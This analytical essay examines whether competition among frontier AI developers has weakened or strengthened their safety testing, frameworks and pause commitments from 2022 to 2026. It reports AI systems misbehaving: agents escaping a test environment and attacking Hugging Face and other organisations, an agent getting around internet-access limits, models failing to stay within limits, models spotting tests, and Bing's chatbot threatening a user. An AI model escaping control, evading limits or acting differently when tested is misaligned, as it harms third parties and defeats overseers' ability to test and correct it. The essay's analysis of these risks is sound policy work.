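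Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become better at telling a test from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. A developer may need to spend more each year to learn as much from testing as it did the year before. Protection can therefore decline even when spending on safety rises.

A developer that neglects safety may also create rivals. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic partly because of disagreements over safety, and Sutskever started another company, Safe Superintelligence, after leaving OpenAI in 2024. An analyst who saw only the totals could conclude that the rivals had caused the neglect.

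Becker and Milbourn partly avoided this problem because Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. Frontier developers don't face similar differences in competition, because a new rival's model competes with all of their models.

The most useful missing figures are each developer's yearly totals for computing power, staff time and money, and the amount of each that went to safety under a single definition. They would need to start before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because that release changed how much developers stood to gain. Some of these records may not exist, because OpenAI apparently never settled how to count its 20% computing pledge. Data from the newest developers and most of the Chinese ones would be the most useful for learning what happens when rivals enter, but these companies disclose the least.

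Safety budgets would also not include the effect of delays, which can shorten a developer's lead by weeks. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) notes that Anthropic held back the training of a powerful model over security concerns.

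## Have developers cut testing or weakened commitments because of rivals?

Outsiders can see changes in testing time and written promises more easily than changes in budgets. Since late 2022, employees and journalists have described several cases in which a developer shortened its tests, published a safety document late or softened a promise while rivals were gaining on it. Timing alone is weak evidence that competition was the cause, because a company that launches just after a rival's announcement may have chosen the date months earlier. Better evidence comes from what people inside the company wrote or said at the time, and from how the company behaved before the rival appeared.

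The table lists the cases that critics cite most often.

| Developer and year | Rival's move | What the developer did | Evidence that rivalry caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–2023 | OpenAI released ChatGPT | Sped up its reviews and released Bard | Strong |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Google dominated web search | Released an erratic chatbot in Bing | Strong on speed, weak on testing |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Google was about to hold its developer conference | Ran the final risk tests on GPT-4o in a week | Fair |
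| OpenAI, 2025 | Several companies were catching up | Gave some testers days instead of months | Fair |
| Google, 2025 | Rivals were releasing models quickly | Published Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety document three weeks late | Fair on speed, weak on testing |
| xAI, 2025 | Rivals were releasing models quickly | Published Grok 4's safety document six weeks late | Weak |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Rivals might advance without safeguards | Dropped its pledge to pause | Strong on the pledge, weak on practice |

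### ChatGPT, Bard and Bing

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google already had a similar chatbot, LaMDA, but had let the public try only a limited demonstration. CNBC reported that at a staff meeting two weeks later, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said wrong answers would do more damage to Google's reputation than to a start-up's.

Google soon accepted more risk. In January 2023, the New York Times described an internal presentation in which the company planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would take in releasing AI and to speed up its ethical reviews. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public on 21 March. Bloomberg later reported that an employee who tried Bard before the launch had called it a "pathological liar". It also reported that Jen Gennai, who ran the reviews, had overruled colleagues who thought Bard wasn't ready. Gennai replied that she had added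 to their list of risks and sent it to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch with extra safeguards.

Google's actions can be compared before and after ChatGPT's release. Google held back one chatbot when it had no serious competitor. Its managers later planned faster reviews, and it released another chatbot within four months of ChatGPT's release. But the public knows about the plan only through news reports, and the chatbots' main danger was false or offensive answers, not catastrophe.

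Microsoft was a distant second to Google in web search, and one of its executives told investors that each percentage point of the search-advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue. On 7 February 2023, Microsoft gave a limited group of users a version of Bing with a chatbot based on GPT-4. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge, referring to Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance."

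Within days, the chatbot had threatened one user and urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. Microsoft then limited conversations to five questions each. It said that long sessions could confuse the model, and that a product like this could improve only if people used it.

Nadella's remark is good evidence of why Microsoft moved quickly, and the case resembles Stafford and colleagues' capable laggard, which gambles because it has little to lose. It is harder to tell whether Microsoft tested less than it would have without Google. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against adding the model to Bing without more training. Microsoft also acknowledged in 2024 that it had run small tests of an early GPT-4 in India in 2022, before the safety board it shared with OpenAI had reviewed them. Microsoft had few chatbot rivals at the time, so carelessness may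 explain those tests just as well as competition does.

### From eight months to one week

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, five weeks after Bing's users got a version of the model. In the system card, the document that describes a model's risks and tests, OpenAI wrote that it had spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements, partly because of the danger of a race. It had also asked forecasters how the launch might speed up rivals. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the effect, but OpenAI went ahead without that delay.

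In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the final risk tests on GPT-4o into one week to keep a launch date in May. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. According to the Wall Street Journal, executives wanted to launch before Google's developer conference, and they did, by one day. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. A member of the testing team told the Post that a week had been enough, but that the company was rethinking its approach.

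The eight months and the single week, which critics often compare, measure different things. The eight months include research and changes to the model, while the week covers only the tests for catastrophic risks that OpenAI had introduced in its new Preparedness Framework. Outside testers began work on GPT-4o in early March, about two months before the launch. A fair comparison would probably still show a large drop, but one far smaller than 35-fold.

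The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, down from several months. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the process and attributed the change to pressure to release models quickly and keep a competitive edge. A person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well.

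Other testers support part of this account. METR, which tested OpenAI's o3 before its release that month, wrote that it had done so in a relatively short time. But the Financial Times' sources knew only how many days they had, so they could not tell whether they would have had more if rivals had been further behind.

### Safety documents that came late

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model, six pages long, on 16 April. The company had promised at an international summit in Seoul in 2024 to be open about how it managed safety risks. Tulsee Doshi, who led the product, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had tested the model for safety and that the document would follow. She also said that Google was releasing models faster to keep up with the industry.

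She linked the pace of releases, but not the amount of testing, to rivals. When a document is missing, the company may have skipped the tests, or it may have run them and not yet written them up. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 that April because, it said, the model was not at the frontier.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 but did not publish its safety document until 20 August. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission, and the criticism also suited their employers' commercial interests. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, though it had not released the results. The case is little evidence about the effect of rivalry, because xAI had not published a system card for its previous model either and so had no established practice to abandon. Legal duties for makers of general-purpose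 models took effect in the European Union on 2 August, which may explain the document's timing.

### Rules that depend on what rivals do

Other evidence comes from the developers' frontier safety frameworks, several of which now include rivals in the rules.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) requires safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Its "Marginal risk" clause lets OpenAI lower these requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm "rigorously" that this has happened, and it must acknowledge the change publicly. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI's safeguards must also remain "more protective than the other AI developer", which it says is meant to avoid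 a race to the bottom.

The idea behind the clause is that strict safeguards achieve little if a criminal can use a rival's model instead. Suppose 100 people try to misuse OpenAI's model and its safeguards stop 99. Those 99 then try a rival's model, whose safeguards stop half, so about 51 people succeed in total. If OpenAI loosened its safeguards to stop only 60, about 70 would succeed. The clause would forbid this change because it increases overall risk. But if the rival had no safeguards, all 100 would succeed either way, and the clause would allow OpenAI to loosen its own a great deal.

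The argument is weaker when the danger comes from the model itself. If a rival's system has a 5% chance of escaping human control, a second system with the same chance adds almost five percentage points of risk, so the rival's carelessness barely reduces the value of OpenAI's precautions. OpenAI's clause still covers self-improvement as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google may consider the safeguards on other public models when it judges whether it has reduced the risk of misuse enough to release a model. If similar models have few safeguards, it reasons, its own release probably adds little risk. But the framework doesn't list other companies' models among the considerations for releasing models that could speed up AI research or act against their makers' intentions. Google may, however, accept a lower level of security against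 theft than it recommends if that matches what others apply to similar models. Google DeepMind (2025) had already called protection against theft a "collective-action problem", because one company's precautions lose much of their value to society if others don't take them.

Clauses like these link safeguards to the number of rivals even if no company intends to race, because a larger field is more likely to include a careless competitor. If each rival independently has a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous system without proper safeguards, the chance that at least one does so is 19% with two rivals and 52% with seven. Several careful companies could then cite the same release as grounds to relax their own rules.

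Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to OpenAI's clause when it appeared. Others thought the framework had promised little to begin with. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that it "isn't much of a commitment" because of how it handles the level of assurance that safeguards must provide. OpenAI would have to announce any use of the clause, and it is not known to have used it. Even an unused clause could matter, because rivals can see that OpenAI may lower its standards if they lower theirs.

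In ordinary release decisions, OpenAI's safety advisers also consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, among other factors, when they judge whether safeguards are good enough. That part of the framework doesn't include the conditions attached to the clause, such as a public acknowledgement. This route could therefore have a larger effect than the clause, and it would be harder for outsiders to detect.

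In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to address laws in California and the EU, and kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. In August it said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release. Google's version 3.1, from April 2026, was still the newest on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page in July.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

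Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set safeguards for each level of model capability. If model capabilities outpaced those safeguards, the policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

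Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says Anthropic cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier.

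The policy still ties delay to rivals' behaviour in some cases involving "highly capable" models. Version 3.0 defines these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The policy does not cover the case in the last row of the table.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor will soon | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
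| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Delay until its own protection is at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Competitors are close behind or ahead, and at least one is careless | No commitment to delay |

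The first row works much like Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. A developer would have to wait for a strong safety argument if it were two years ahead, but might not if it were two months ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI are so close in capability that the first row would probably not apply if either built such a model soon. The second row requires good behaviour from every competitor at the frontier, so it also becomes harder to satisfy as the number of competitors grows.

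Anthropic has linked the change to competition more openly than any other developer in these cases. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to the blog post *Anthropic drops safety pledge* (2026). Firstpost reported that the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

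In the policy, Anthropic expresses a fear that careless rivals could overtake a developer that pauses, but says this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic's (2026) announcement also gave reasons that have little to do with rivals. Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. Such trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they end. The political climate had also turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to provide alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

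Technical difficulty alone would not explain Anthropic's rewrite, because a company that cannot build a required safeguard can keep its promise by pausing. Pausing was unattractive because other developers would continue, so competition is a necessary part of Anthropic's explanation. An outsider may still doubt that explanation, since blaming careless rivals is more flattering than saying that a pause would cost too much money.

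The old pledge also had an exception. A footnote in version 2.0 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to act. The footnote came six months before OpenAI adopted its clause. Contributors to the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed over how to read the earlier policy. One argued that the text plainly read as unconditional, which would make the change "massive".

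Anthropic weakened a promise about the future but did not clearly weaken any current practice. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that the company did not lower any existing safeguard. The new policy also requires regular public reports on risk. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that other developers' models are dangerous anyway, it must compare itself with them in the report and get approval from its board and an independent trust. OpenAI's framework has no such requirement when its advisers weigh baseline risk.

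The loss of credibility may matter more than the change in wording. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such commitments as worthless. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm can slow its rivals by credibly committing to a slower path. Anthropic's rivals have less reason to believe such a commitment from it after seeing it withdraw a pledge.

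Later versions have kept the table's commitments but softened their tone. Version 3.1, in April 2026, made explicit that Anthropic could still pause in other circumstances. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of July 2026, version 3.4, adds that the company "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. The company would still make that decision when pausing would hurt it most.

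### Faster tests, smaller steps and looser rules

Better tools could explain some of the drop in testing time. OpenAI says in its framework that it can now improve models more often and with less training, so it needs automated tests that keep up, along with periodic "deep dives" to check those tests. A developer that once spent eight months a year testing one model and now spends one month on each of eight models does the same amount of testing. Successive models are also similar, so much of what testers learn about one applies to the next.

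But if some dangers take two months to find, as the GPT-4 tester said, eight separate one-month tests could all miss them. The deep dives would fill this gap only if they ran long enough and OpenAI waited for the results. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) describes the heavier use of automated tests as a way to speed up product development, so the new tools may be a response to competitive pressure. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to run the older, slower tests on a recent model and see whether they found anything the fast ones had missed.

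Staged release also explains part of the pattern. A developer can test less beforehand if it starts with few users and watches closely. OpenAI launched GPT-4o's text features in May 2024 but postponed its new voice features in June for more safety work, and first gave them to a small group of users at the end of July. This justification fits Gemini 2.5 Pro less well. Google called the model experimental but made it free to all users of its app within a week, more than two weeks before the safety document appeared.

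The cases from 2022 to 2024 also give little evidence about whether the number of rivals matters. Google was reacting to OpenAI, Microsoft was challenging Google, and OpenAI chose its launch date with Google's conference in mind. One competitor was enough to create each of these pressures, just as Airbus was enough to make Boeing hurry. Even a monopolist gains by selling a finished AI model sooner, which Gan's model represents with a discounting term. The 2025 reports about OpenAI come from a more crowded market, but they do not separate the effect of six rivals from that of one or two close ones.

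A company may see less reason to keep a safety rule that regulators are relaxing. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk, saying that it didn't meet the new criteria for severe harm and that usage rules could address it. Fortune noted that some members of the European Parliament were worried at the time that a draft EU code had made tests for similar dangers voluntary.

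Stricter laws can also discourage voluntary promises. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, can penalise a large developer that breaks its own published framework, which makes ambitious pledges riskier to publish. Anthropic rewrote its policy less than two months after the law took effect, but the law is at best a partial explanation, because Anthropic uses a separate document to comply with it.

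Some rules changed when they first became inconvenient, regardless of what rivals were doing. Anthropic's original policy required tests every three months. In 2024 the company finished one set three days late, then extended the interval to six months, saying that the short deadline had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It said the relevant danger came from many people tricking the model, not from an employee stealing it. Both reasons are plausible, and a company with no rivals could have given them.

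OpenAI's slowdown in 2026 is the clearest counterexample to a steady decline in testing and commitments. Its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, and early evidence suggested that its Astra model might reach the framework's "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

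OpenAI accepted that safety tax while level with Anthropic. In the simple two-firm formula, the break-in raised h, the damage a careless firm itself suffers, enough that the gain from speed no longer outweighed it. The response was still looser than a literal reading of the 2025 framework might suggest. For a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards, but in August 2026 OpenAI kept many Astra workloads paused and let others continue under security requirements it was still putting in place.

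## Have developers raised their safety standards to match or outdo rivals?

OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 followed an accident with its own models, so it is weak evidence that rivals can raise a developer's standards. In a race to the top, one company's improvement to a practice leads another to do something it would not otherwise have done. Several safety practices have spread across the industry since 2023. The order in which companies adopted them is easy to establish, but their reasons are less clear because governments were often asking for the same practices at the same time.

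### Who copied Anthropic's framework?

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies had followed by early 2025.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| October 2023 | Britain asks leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a trial version of its Preparedness Framework |
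| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promise to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris |
| Mid-2024 | Magic and Naver publish frameworks |
| Around February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere, G42 and Nvidia publish theirs as the Paris summit takes place |

OpenAI is the developer most likely to have imitated Anthropic. The two competed directly, OpenAI published its safety policy within three months of Anthropic's, and no government had set it a deadline. But OpenAI had already said in October, when Britain asked for its policies, that it was writing a similar one. ARC Evals, the research group now called METR, had advised Anthropic and was urging the whole industry to adopt such policies, so OpenAI may have been following the same advice.

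The dates of the later safety frameworks suggest that companies were responding to governments, since companies copying a rival would have had no reason to wait for a summit. Four more companies signed the Seoul commitments after the summit, bringing the total to 20. Three of the 20 already had frameworks. Of the other 17, two published one in the next eight months, seven did so around the Paris summit deadline, and eight missed it.

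Officials may have taken the idea from Anthropic, though. In October 2023, about five weeks after Anthropic's policy appeared, the British government listed this kind of framework first in a paper on good practice. If Anthropic's policy inspired that paper, it raised other companies' standards through governments. Nobody can say whether Britain would have asked for frameworks anyway.

Some developers followed their rivals by publishing safety frameworks with less substance. xAI's draft of February 2025 applied only to future models, and the company took six months to finish it after giving itself three.

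Frameworks did lead to stronger safeguards later that year. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter "ASL-3" protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. Eight weeks later, OpenAI did much the same for ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI may have been imitating Anthropic, or two evenly matched companies may have built models with similar risks at about the same time and each followed its own framework.

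### Rivals as inspectors

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results on 27 August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated too readily with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer but gave more wrong answers, and they were harder to trick into ignoring their safety rules.

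Unlike the New York garages, rivals testing each other's models have no customers to lose by being strict. They will look hard for faults but may also exaggerate them. In this exercise, each company published unflattering results about its own models as well as its competitor's, which makes exaggeration less likely.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave up little by testing each other's models, because the models were already on sale and neither company delayed a release. No other developer took part, and either company could withdraw the other's access. Weeks before the results appeared, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary commercial access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service, though it said it would still allow access for safety testing.

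### Do customers choose a safer supplier?

The theory of product quality predicts a race to the top if customers reward safety. In 2024, Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, asked 600 people who buy technology for American companies why they changed AI models. The top reasons were security and safety (46%), price (44%) and performance (42%), which are too close to rank in a survey of that size. The survey also grouped security with safety, and a bank worried about leaks of its customers' data may have no interest in whether the model could help someone attack a stranger.

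Menlo's 2025 survey found that buyers who changed models mainly wanted better performance. Only 11% had changed suppliers in the previous year. Menlo owns a stake in Anthropic, which markets itself on safety, so Menlo had no obvious reason to play down safety as a motive. Anthropic's sales have grown very quickly, but its models are also popular for writing code, and no published figures separate sales won by safety from sales won by coding ability.

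Anthropic's chief executive puts more weight on recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He adds that customers and the media "sometimes" have a similar effect.

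Only the rival companies could confirm this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but points out that candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Rivals would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. Companies competing for recruits also have a reason to address whatever AI researchers care about, which may include dangers that customers never notice. Recruitment would then do more than sales to encourage work on controlling advanced AI.

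### The July break-in and the August lull

The events of 2026 are a better test, because companies slowed down publicly and their rivals had to decide how to respond. In July, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from the closed environment where OpenAI was testing them, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Holland & Knight calls this the first verifiable case of a major developer losing control of its own model during a structured test.

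OpenAI announced its two-week training pause on 18 August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August it reported that it had stopped some outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared this period to a yellow flag in motor racing, when every driver must slow down and nobody may overtake. He noted that the comparison is flawed because no formal agreement required any developer to slow down.

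Both companies had just learned that their models could break into other people's systems, so each had its own reason to slow down. This is a simpler and better explanation for the two pauses than the pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe, though they resemble it. Firms that were pacing each other would have watched for the other to start again, but OpenAI restarted its largest run three days before Anthropic described its own pause, and neither company said that its decision depended on the other's. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

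### Promises in September

Amodei published the first *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed that developers let in outside evaluators, that companies and governments in democracies coordinate the pace of development, and that the United States seek wider agreement with China. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed for pacing.

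Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the commitment, which would give evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trained its models as well as the finished products.

Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would do the same, which is the clearest case of one developer matching another's safety promise. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the essay that day but made no specific promise. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also voiced support. Seventeen days after Altman's promise, six companies agreed to outside audits in the White House Accord.

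Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested on 15 September that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. The delay supports the idea that companies will be careful without coordination, but only Meta knows how much safety had to do with it. Meta was also about eight points behind the leaders on Epoch AI's index in August, so it was not risking a lead by waiting.

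A few days after the essay appeared, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks. The talks seemed to be about cooperation on safety rather than a general slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable, which relayed a Bloomberg report.

### Two versions of employee-like access

Anthropic started its evaluator programme 33 days after the essay, and OpenAI announced its own after 65. The two programmes differ a good deal.

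| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November |
| Who | Six people from METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they examine | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Agreed questions, mostly about whether models misbehave and whether safeguards would catch it |
| Contact with staff | Employees may talk to METR much as they would to a colleague | Limited mainly to approved employees, and evaluators must ask to speak to others |
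| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can remove narrow categories of information | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what evaluators and a company know about the company's systems. METR's six staff have company computers and office space, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged material or some details of how Anthropic designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a deletion was justified, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports. Other evaluators get less, and SecureBio, which studies biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

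OpenAI's programme is narrower than Altman's promise. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project with a team of six, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week one, while the September wording called for ongoing access. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the first task on Amodei's list. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

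Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who said that evaluators had no access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise". Korbak had a grievance, since OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety researchers. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

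Anthropic's example alone probably did not produce even this much. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents the programme as part of the company's commitments under the White House Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI the same week, alleging that the company had lost control of its systems in 80 incidents. The result fits the warning that rivals might match each other's policies while doing less of the work. Even so, OpenAI let outsiders examine unreleased models and the records of its largest training run of a particular kind, and it might not have done so if its closest rival had promised nothing.

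Anthropic's version has critics too. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR doesn't take payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though developers give it free use of their models. Unlike credit-rating agencies, it therefore doesn't depend on fees, but it still depends on developers for access.

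### What METR could not publish

METR, which had been studying the pace of Anthropic's research since August under a separate arrangement, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), largely because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic was therefore speeding up during the year in which its chief executive asked the industry to slow down, though most of that year came before his essay.

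Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

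Developers may keep research secret to protect their lead or to avoid accelerating the industry. Both reasons come from competition, and they are hard to separate because either would lead a developer to withhold the same information. In Gan's model, the race ends if every developer publishes its findings at the same time, but a developer that published alone would mostly help its rivals catch up.

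By contrast, OpenAI published figures in November showing how the perplexity of its models had changed over time and asked other developers to do the same, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. If every developer reported it for unreleased models, each could see a rival speeding up before the rival released a product. Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts that pacing is easier to sustain when developers can detect this sooner. OpenAI's figures show how fast its models improve but not how it improves them, so publishing them gives away less than publishing the evidence that Anthropic withheld.

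### Did rivals follow?

OpenAI slowed down again in late September, after reporting that an agent in training had got around limits on its internet access. It said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release in October, because in tests the model did not reliably stay within set limits.

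The table compares the four slowdowns. It leaves out the evaluator programmes, which did not delay any model.

| Slowdown | What rivals did | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Anthropic paused its riskier training for several weeks | Both had accidents of their own |
| Meta's delay of a Muse model | No visible response | A follower's delay puts little pressure on the leaders |
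| OpenAI, late September | Anthropic released two new models on 9 November | Racing, or rivals that did not share OpenAI's problem |
| Anthropic, November to January | OpenAI and Google released new models in mid-November | Too early to judge |

No developer has yet announced that it is slowing down because a rival did. Fudenberg and Koh's racing equilibrium predicts this, but the same would happen if the companies thought the danger was still too small to make slowing down worthwhile. The companies did respond to accidents. The two-firm formula predicted this because an accident makes carelessness more damaging to the firm that had it, whatever its rivals do.

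Gan's model instead predicts that, in a field of eight firms, a small act of restraint by one will lead the others to speed up unless the prize is enormous. The record shows no such acceleration after any of the pauses. But release dates are a poor guide, because a company makes the important decisions months earlier. If a model takes five months to train and test, one released on 17 November reflects decisions made in June, before any of the slowdowns. If a rival sped up or slowed down in response to OpenAI's September pause, its release dates might not reflect that until early 2027.

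Competitors' products may also have limited how long OpenAI could wait. Tech Trenches' sceptical newsletter *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei asked the industry to slow down. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after the report that it had shelved 6.1. Outsiders can't tell whether the new safeguards were ready by then or OpenAI accepted weaker ones than it wanted.

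### Six weeks in November

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended), though no accident had prompted the delay.

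If Anthropic did pause pretraining for six weeks, it is the most interesting case of the year, because in the race models a company in its position has little reason to wait. Anthropic and OpenAI were about level, and Anthropic's policy did not commit it to delay when a careless rival was close behind. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's point that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes six weeks "very substantial". The median leading model has stayed in first place for only slightly longer than that.

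The delay may hurt Anthropic less than it seems. Anthropic gets part of the benefit of protecting the model from theft, because this keeps competitors from getting it. The company also has more customer demand than its chips can serve, so chips that are not pretraining a new model can earn money in the meantime. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects are continuing, which Amodei acknowledges will make up some of the lost time.

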